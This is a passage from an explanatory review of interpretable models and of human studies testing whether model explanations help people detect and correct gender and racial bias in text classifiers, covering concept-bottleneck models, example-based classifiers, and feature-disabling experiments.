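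An exact explanation can be long, because a linear model can have thousands of weights. But an auditor can add up the weights of any set of words to get their exact combined effect on the score. In the surgeon example, this would reveal the 40 small penalties even though none ranks among the top five.

Readable models can still be unfair. De-Arteaga and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier correctly classified a much smaller share of female surgeons than of male surgeons. A linear model also has to give "gay" the same weight in an insult and in "I am a gay man". A neural network can learn to treat the two differently, so choosing a readable model to detect toxicity could make decisions less fair as well as less accurate.

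### Language models with a layer of concepts

Concept-bottleneck models are designed to combine the accuracy of a neural network with a readable final step. The network scores a text on named concepts, such as "has surgical training", and a simple formula then predicts the label from those scores alone. An auditor can read the concepts and their weights, but the network that produces the scores remains hard to explain.

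*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports that its model is as accurate as the equivalent model without a concept layer. An earlier design used GPT-4 to label the concepts in every text, which was so slow that it was tested on only 250 texts per dataset. At 90% accuracy, a test on 250 texts has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so it could easily miss a small loss. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which adds concept layers at several depths of a transformer, compares its method with earlier designs on classifying news articles by topic. Success on that task doesn't show that a short list of concepts is enough for judging hate speech or CVs.

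A concept layer can also carry information that its labels don't mention, which is called concept leakage. Suppose the concepts "surgical training" and "operating experience" both score 0.80 for a man, while a woman with the same record scores 0.80 and 0.78. A formula with weights of −50 and +50 on the two concepts would make her log-odds of "surgeon" 1 lower than his, although the two appear equally qualified.

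Rounding each score to yes or no would remove this difference. *Chat-CBM* (2025) instead passes the concepts to a language model as words. According to the paper, this prevents leakage but limits what the model can represent if the list of concepts is incomplete.

Preventing leakage would not remove every form of gender bias. The network might answer "yes" to "shows leadership" more often for men than for women who have done the same work. Even a correct answer to "has worked as a midwife" can act as a proxy for gender, because most midwives are women. An auditor can look for the first problem by swapping the gender in a biography and checking whether any concept score changes. To measure how much information about gender the concept scores contain in total, the auditor can train a separate classifier to predict gender from them.

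### Explaining a prediction by its training examples

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, kept a trained neural network's representation of each text but replaced its final step with a simpler classifier whose predictions come from identifiable training examples. They tried three kinds:

- Nearest neighbours: the most similar training examples vote on the label.
- Decision tree: a series of rules sorts the text into a group of training examples, which then vote.
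- L-means: the text gets the label of the nearest of two or three large clusters of training examples.

They tested these on ToxiGen, a set of statements that GPT-3 generated, and on e-SNLI, where a model judges how two sentences are logically related. The table gives the results with BART, a language model from 2019.

| Classifier | Accuracy, ToxiGen | Toxic statements found | Accuracy, e-SNLI |
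|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 80.9% | 70.1% | 90.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.6% | 66.5% | 90.4% |
| Decision tree | 81.2% | 60.2% | 89.4% |
| L-means | 79.9% | 70.1% | 87.5% |

The accuracies are close, which supports Rudin's view, but the mix of errors differs. The published percentages imply that the decision tree missed 28 more of the 284 toxic statements than the original network did, but wrongly flagged 31 fewer harmless ones, so its accuracy was slightly higher. The tree would therefore give less protection to people targeted by toxic statements.

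The explanations are faithful to the new classifier, not to the original network, and only if they show every example that voted. Suppose three of five neighbours are toxic and two, including the closest, are harmless. A reader who saw only the closest neighbour would expect a prediction of harmless, but the classifier would predict toxic. Su and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller set of neighbours whose majority matches the prediction. This makes the explanation more convincing but could hide how close the vote was.

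A few neighbours can also understate how much evidence supports a decision. On ToxiGen, Su and colleagues had to remove a median of 211 training examples to reverse a nearest-neighbour prediction and 6,377 to reverse an L-means prediction.

The examples also don't show why the network represents them as similar. If a female surgeon's nearest neighbours are all nurses, the cause could be the duties or the pronouns in her biography. Brandl and colleagues found that a classifier's representations of biographies often reveal gender, so similarity may well depend partly on gender. Changing the pronouns and finding the neighbours again would show whether it does in her case.

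## Studies of people who read the explanations

An explanation that shows a bias helps only if its reader notices the bias, recognises it as unfair and responds usefully. Researchers have tested these steps by having people make decisions with a biased model, audit its predictions or switch off parts of it. Readers often noticed an obvious bias, but they were poor at working out which predictions were wrong because of it.

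### Gendered and task-relevant highlights

For *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) recruited 600 people online to decide whether biographies from Bias in Bios described professors or teachers. Each participant read 14 biographies, saw a model's recommendation for each, and earned £0.05 per correct answer. A third saw only the recommendations, while the others also saw LIME highlights from one of two models. One model could use only task-relevant words, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd", and the other only words that predict gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also "dance" and "engineering". Both models gave the same recommendations for all 14 biographies, so only the highlights differed.

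Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong. The models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlights, 56.9% with task-relevant highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences could be due to chance. Participants who accepted every recommendation would have been right 57.1% of the time.

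Participants who saw the gendered highlights gave the model an average fairness rating of 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw the task-relevant highlights. They were also 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation, according to Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?* Across both groups, people who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. When the model called a woman a teacher, participants who saw gendered highlights were more likely to change the answer to "professor" whether or not she was one, so the extra overrides were not concentrated on the model's mistakes.

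Gendered highlights still narrowed the gap in error rates between female and male professors, from about 19 percentage points to 9.7. Without highlights, participants mistook 41.3% of the female professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the male professors. Task-relevant highlights widened the gap because participants accepted more of the recommendations to classify men as professors.

With this mix of biographies, the gap can shrink without any improvement in judgment. Twelve of the 14 recommendations fitted the stereotype, and half of those were wrong. Someone who accepted every recommendation would misjudge three of the four female professors and none of the three male professors, a gap of 75 percentage points. Someone who tossed a coin for the 12 stereotyped recommendations and accepted the other two would, on average, misjudge 37.5% of the female professors and 50% of the male ones,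 a gap of 12.5 percentage points. Expected accuracy is 57.1% either way. If most of those 12 recommendations had been right, as one would hope in a real system, overriding them at random would have lowered accuracy.

The task-relevant highlights may be more worrying, because they gave readers no reason to doubt a model that made the same stereotyped errors. Each participant saw only one kind of highlight, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a model that relied on pronouns in some biographies and on qualifications in others.

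### Women's colleges in loan decisions

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers directly how fair a model is. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They asked 350 participants in the United States to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each applicant's profile combined real data from the lending website Prosper with an invented gender or university. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, and others saw the university, with a women's college serving as a proxy for gender.

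In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so the women's acceptance rate was 0.67 times the men's. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each item in the profile had changed the prediction. After the first ten applicants, all participants learned that the model had failed the 80% rule, a guideline in US discrimination law under which this ratio should be at least 0.8. Some of those who saw universities also learned how strongly each one was associated with women or men. Everyone then judged ten more applicants.

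The table shows how the participants' fairness ratings, on a five-point scale, and the ratio in their own decisions changed.

| Profile showed | Comparison | Fairness rating | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Chart or no chart | −0.89 | −0.13 |
| University | Chart or no chart | +0.11 (not significant) | −0.10 |
| University | Before and after both disclosures, no chart | −0.42 | +0.06 (not significant) |
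| University | Before and after bias disclosure, with chart | −0.43 | +0.10 |
| University | Before and after both disclosures, with chart | −0.66 | +0.16 |
| University | Chart and both disclosures, or neither | −0.46 | +0.03 (not significant) |

The charts helped people notice the bias when the profile stated gender, but not when the model used the university. In both cases, people who saw a chart made less fair decisions. Their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points with gender and 7 with universities, while their rate for men stayed about the same. In a 2023 study of bids for rental housing, Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin had also found that explanations of a biased model made people's decisions less fair.

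The participants' comments suggest how this happened. One agreed that a woman would repay late because she seemed to have "more negatives than positives", but without the bar for gender, the positives would have outweighed the negatives. When charts showed a negative weight for women's colleges, some participants described them as poor colleges. Participants without charts relied more on their own opinion of a college.

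This seems to conflict with the biography experiment, in which visible reliance on gender made people override the model more often. One possible reason is that the gendered highlights showed no legitimate basis for the model's answer, whereas a loan chart showed gender next to the loan amount and the applicant's job. A reader of the chart could object to the use of gender and still trust the overall prediction.

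Telling people about the bias mainly helped those who had a chart. Without one, learning about both the bias and the universities made participants rate the model as less fair, but their decisions did not change significantly. With a chart, the ratio rose by 0.10 after the bias disclosure alone and by 0.16 after both disclosures. Each figure has a standard error of 0.035, so it is unclear whether also disclosing the correlation helped. The last row of the table shows that people with a chart and both disclosures made no fairer decisions than people with no chart and no disclosures, so the disclosures mostly undid the harm from the chart.

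Some of these effects are hard to interpret. All participants received the bias disclosure before the second set of applicants, so its effect cannot be separated from the effect of practice. The researchers also counted "neutral" answers as agreement with the model, although some participants chose "neutral" because they had recognised the bias. The charts raised accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the researchers had built the gender gap into the repayment data, so agreeing with the biased model counted as accurate.

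### Ease of reading and success at finding bias

In a small study by Wang and colleagues, six annotators audited predictions on 48 comments in which race was a possible source of bias. Half of the predictions came from BERT and half from Qwen3-4B. For each comment, an annotator saw attributions from three methods and rated each from 1 to 5 on how easy it was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers then calculated how closely the bias ratings tracked individual unfairness.

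| Method | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.43 | 2.92 |
| Attention weights | 0.40 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.34 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.25 | 2.52 |
| Gradient times input (L2) | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| Gradient times input (mean) | −0.08 | 2.44 |

The annotators found the L2 version of gradient times input the easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them find bias. The same method was among the best for Qwen3-4B in the automatic test, which used only the score of the sensitive word. People see the scores for the whole comment and may pay less attention to that word. Four of the six annotators said that unsigned scores helped them more, and the correlation was indeed higher for occlusion scores when their sign was ignored.

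The sample is too small to rank the methods. If each of the 48 comments counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.17 to 0.64 for the best method and from −0.17 to 0.39 for the L2 version of gradient times input. The annotators also never rated bias without an explanation. Some of their success may have come from the comments themselves, so the study cannot show how much the explanations helped.

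### Complete and shortened explanations

None of these experiments varied the length of the explanation. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, did so with invented medical cases about aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. An explanation was a list of weights, one for each of the alien's traits. There were four versions:

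- a complete list, as faithful as possible
- a sparse list, with some weights set to zero
- a robust list, which changed little between similar aliens
- a list that was both sparse and robust

The researchers first ran the tasks on small decision trees that simulated readers, then tested the predictions on people. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, leaving 7 to 13 people in each group. Participants studied 10 solved examples and then answered 30 questions.

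In one task that closely resembles a bias audit, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait in a diagnosis. The trait often had a small weight, about 0.05, which appeared in the complete list but could be missing from a shortened one. People did significantly better with the complete list than with any of the other three. They tended to check whether the trait's weight was exactly zero. This works with a complete list, but when a shortened list omits a small weight, it leads people to conclude wrongly that the doctor didn't use the trait.

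In a second task, participants predicted whether an alien's risk score would rise or fall after one measurement changed. The simulated readers did best with the robust list, not the complete one, because the robust list described the general trend and ignored small local fluctuations. For the human participants as a whole, the robust list significantly outperformed only the sparse list, but it beat all three alternatives among those who scored in the top half of their group.

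In a third task, participants predicted the diagnosis from the traits and weights, which took some mental arithmetic. The simulation suggested that sparse lists would be best for readers who could process only two weights. Under time pressure, the full set of participants showed no significant differences. The top half did better with the sparse list than with the complete one, but that comparison had only about five people per group. Even with ten people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. The null result therefore doesn't show that length is unimportant to hurried readers.

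Across all participants, the researchers found 7 of the 17 differences that the simulation had predicted. They had favoured test questions on which the simulated readers did better with the preferred explanation, so the experiment shows that such differences can occur but not how large they usually are.

Nofshin and colleagues contrast a rejected loan applicant, who may want only the main factors, with an employee checking for illegal factors, who needs to see even small influences. The concise explanation that European law requires suits the applicant better than the employee. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of an explanation's compactness on how well people can predict a model's output. Schoeffer and colleagues list this paper among several studies in which explanations made people worse at following a model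 when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong.

### Switching off biased features

Readers can also use explanations to repair a classifier. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, asked crowd workers to judge the internal features of small neural networks. Each network had 30 features, which responded to phrases of two to four words. For each feature, the workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly in the training data. Ten workers each chose the label the phrases suggested, or said the phrases could fit either label. If the majority chose a different label from the one the network used the feature for, the researchers switched the feature off. They then retrained the network's final layer on the original data.

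Workers could usually tell relevant features from irrelevant ones. In a test on restaurant reviews, switching off the ten features they rated highest lowered the average F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, while switching off the ten they rated lowest raised it slightly, to 0.743. Workers also improved a classifier that separated Christian from atheist texts and had learned to rely on people's names. After their changes, its F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the original newsgroup posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere.

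Gender bias was harder to remove. The table gives results for biographies of surgeons and nurses and for texts labelled as abusive or not. Disparity here is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's error rate and the overall rate, a measure from Dixon and colleagues.

| Data | Who chose the features | F1 | Disparity, false positives | Disparity, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
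| Biographies | Nobody (original) | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies | Crowd workers | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies | One annotator | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive language | Nobody (original) | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive language | Crowd workers | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
| Abusive language | One annotator | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

The workers' choices reduced the disparities on the biographies but increased them on the abusive texts, mainly for false positives. Their instructions told them not to treat gendered words as a sign of either label, but many features combined gender with legitimate evidence. One feature responded to phrases such as "these girls are terrible", which the workers reasonably judged relevant to abuse, so they left it on. Retraining could then give such mixed features more weight, which may be why the disparity grew.

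Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues therefore had one annotator switch off every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gendered word, even if they also contained good evidence. On the abusive texts, this rule removed an average of 18 of the 30 features, compared with 12 for the workers. It reduced both disparities below their original values but lowered F1 by 0.04. When the researchers tested the same networks on Wikipedia comments, the workers' choices again increased the bias, while the stricter rule left the disparity in false positives close to its original value.

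The stricter rule worked partly because it required little judgment. A program with a list of gendered words could have applied it, but only after someone had identified gender as the problem. The researchers also devised the rule after seeing the workers' results, and the evidence for it comes from one annotator's choices for three networks per task. The workers had difficulty because they could only keep or discard a whole feature. SHIFT had more success with a similar approach, but its features came from a sparse autoencoder, which may separate gender from occupation more cleanly.

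### Professional readers and language models

Most of these participants were crowd workers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. A moderator familiar with reclaimed slurs might recognise an unfair attribution that a crowd worker would miss. A loan officer might be more confident about overriding a model, or quicker to accept a familiar pattern. Goyal and colleagues note that their participants were not financial experts, and worry that people who repeatedly see explanations of biased predictions may come to see the bias as valid. Testing this would require following the same readers over weeks or months.

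Only the study by Wang and colleagues included a language model, and its annotators read word scores, not written reasons. When a model ranks one applicant higher because of race but its written reasons mention only skills and experience, those reasons resemble the task-relevant highlights in the biography experiment, which made readers more likely to accept stereotyped recommendations. Written reasons could have a stronger effect because they are easier to follow, or a weaker one because a reader can check them against the CV. Researchers could settle this by giving professional recruiters decisions that swap tests had already shown to depend on race, and including the model's reasons for only some of the recruiters.
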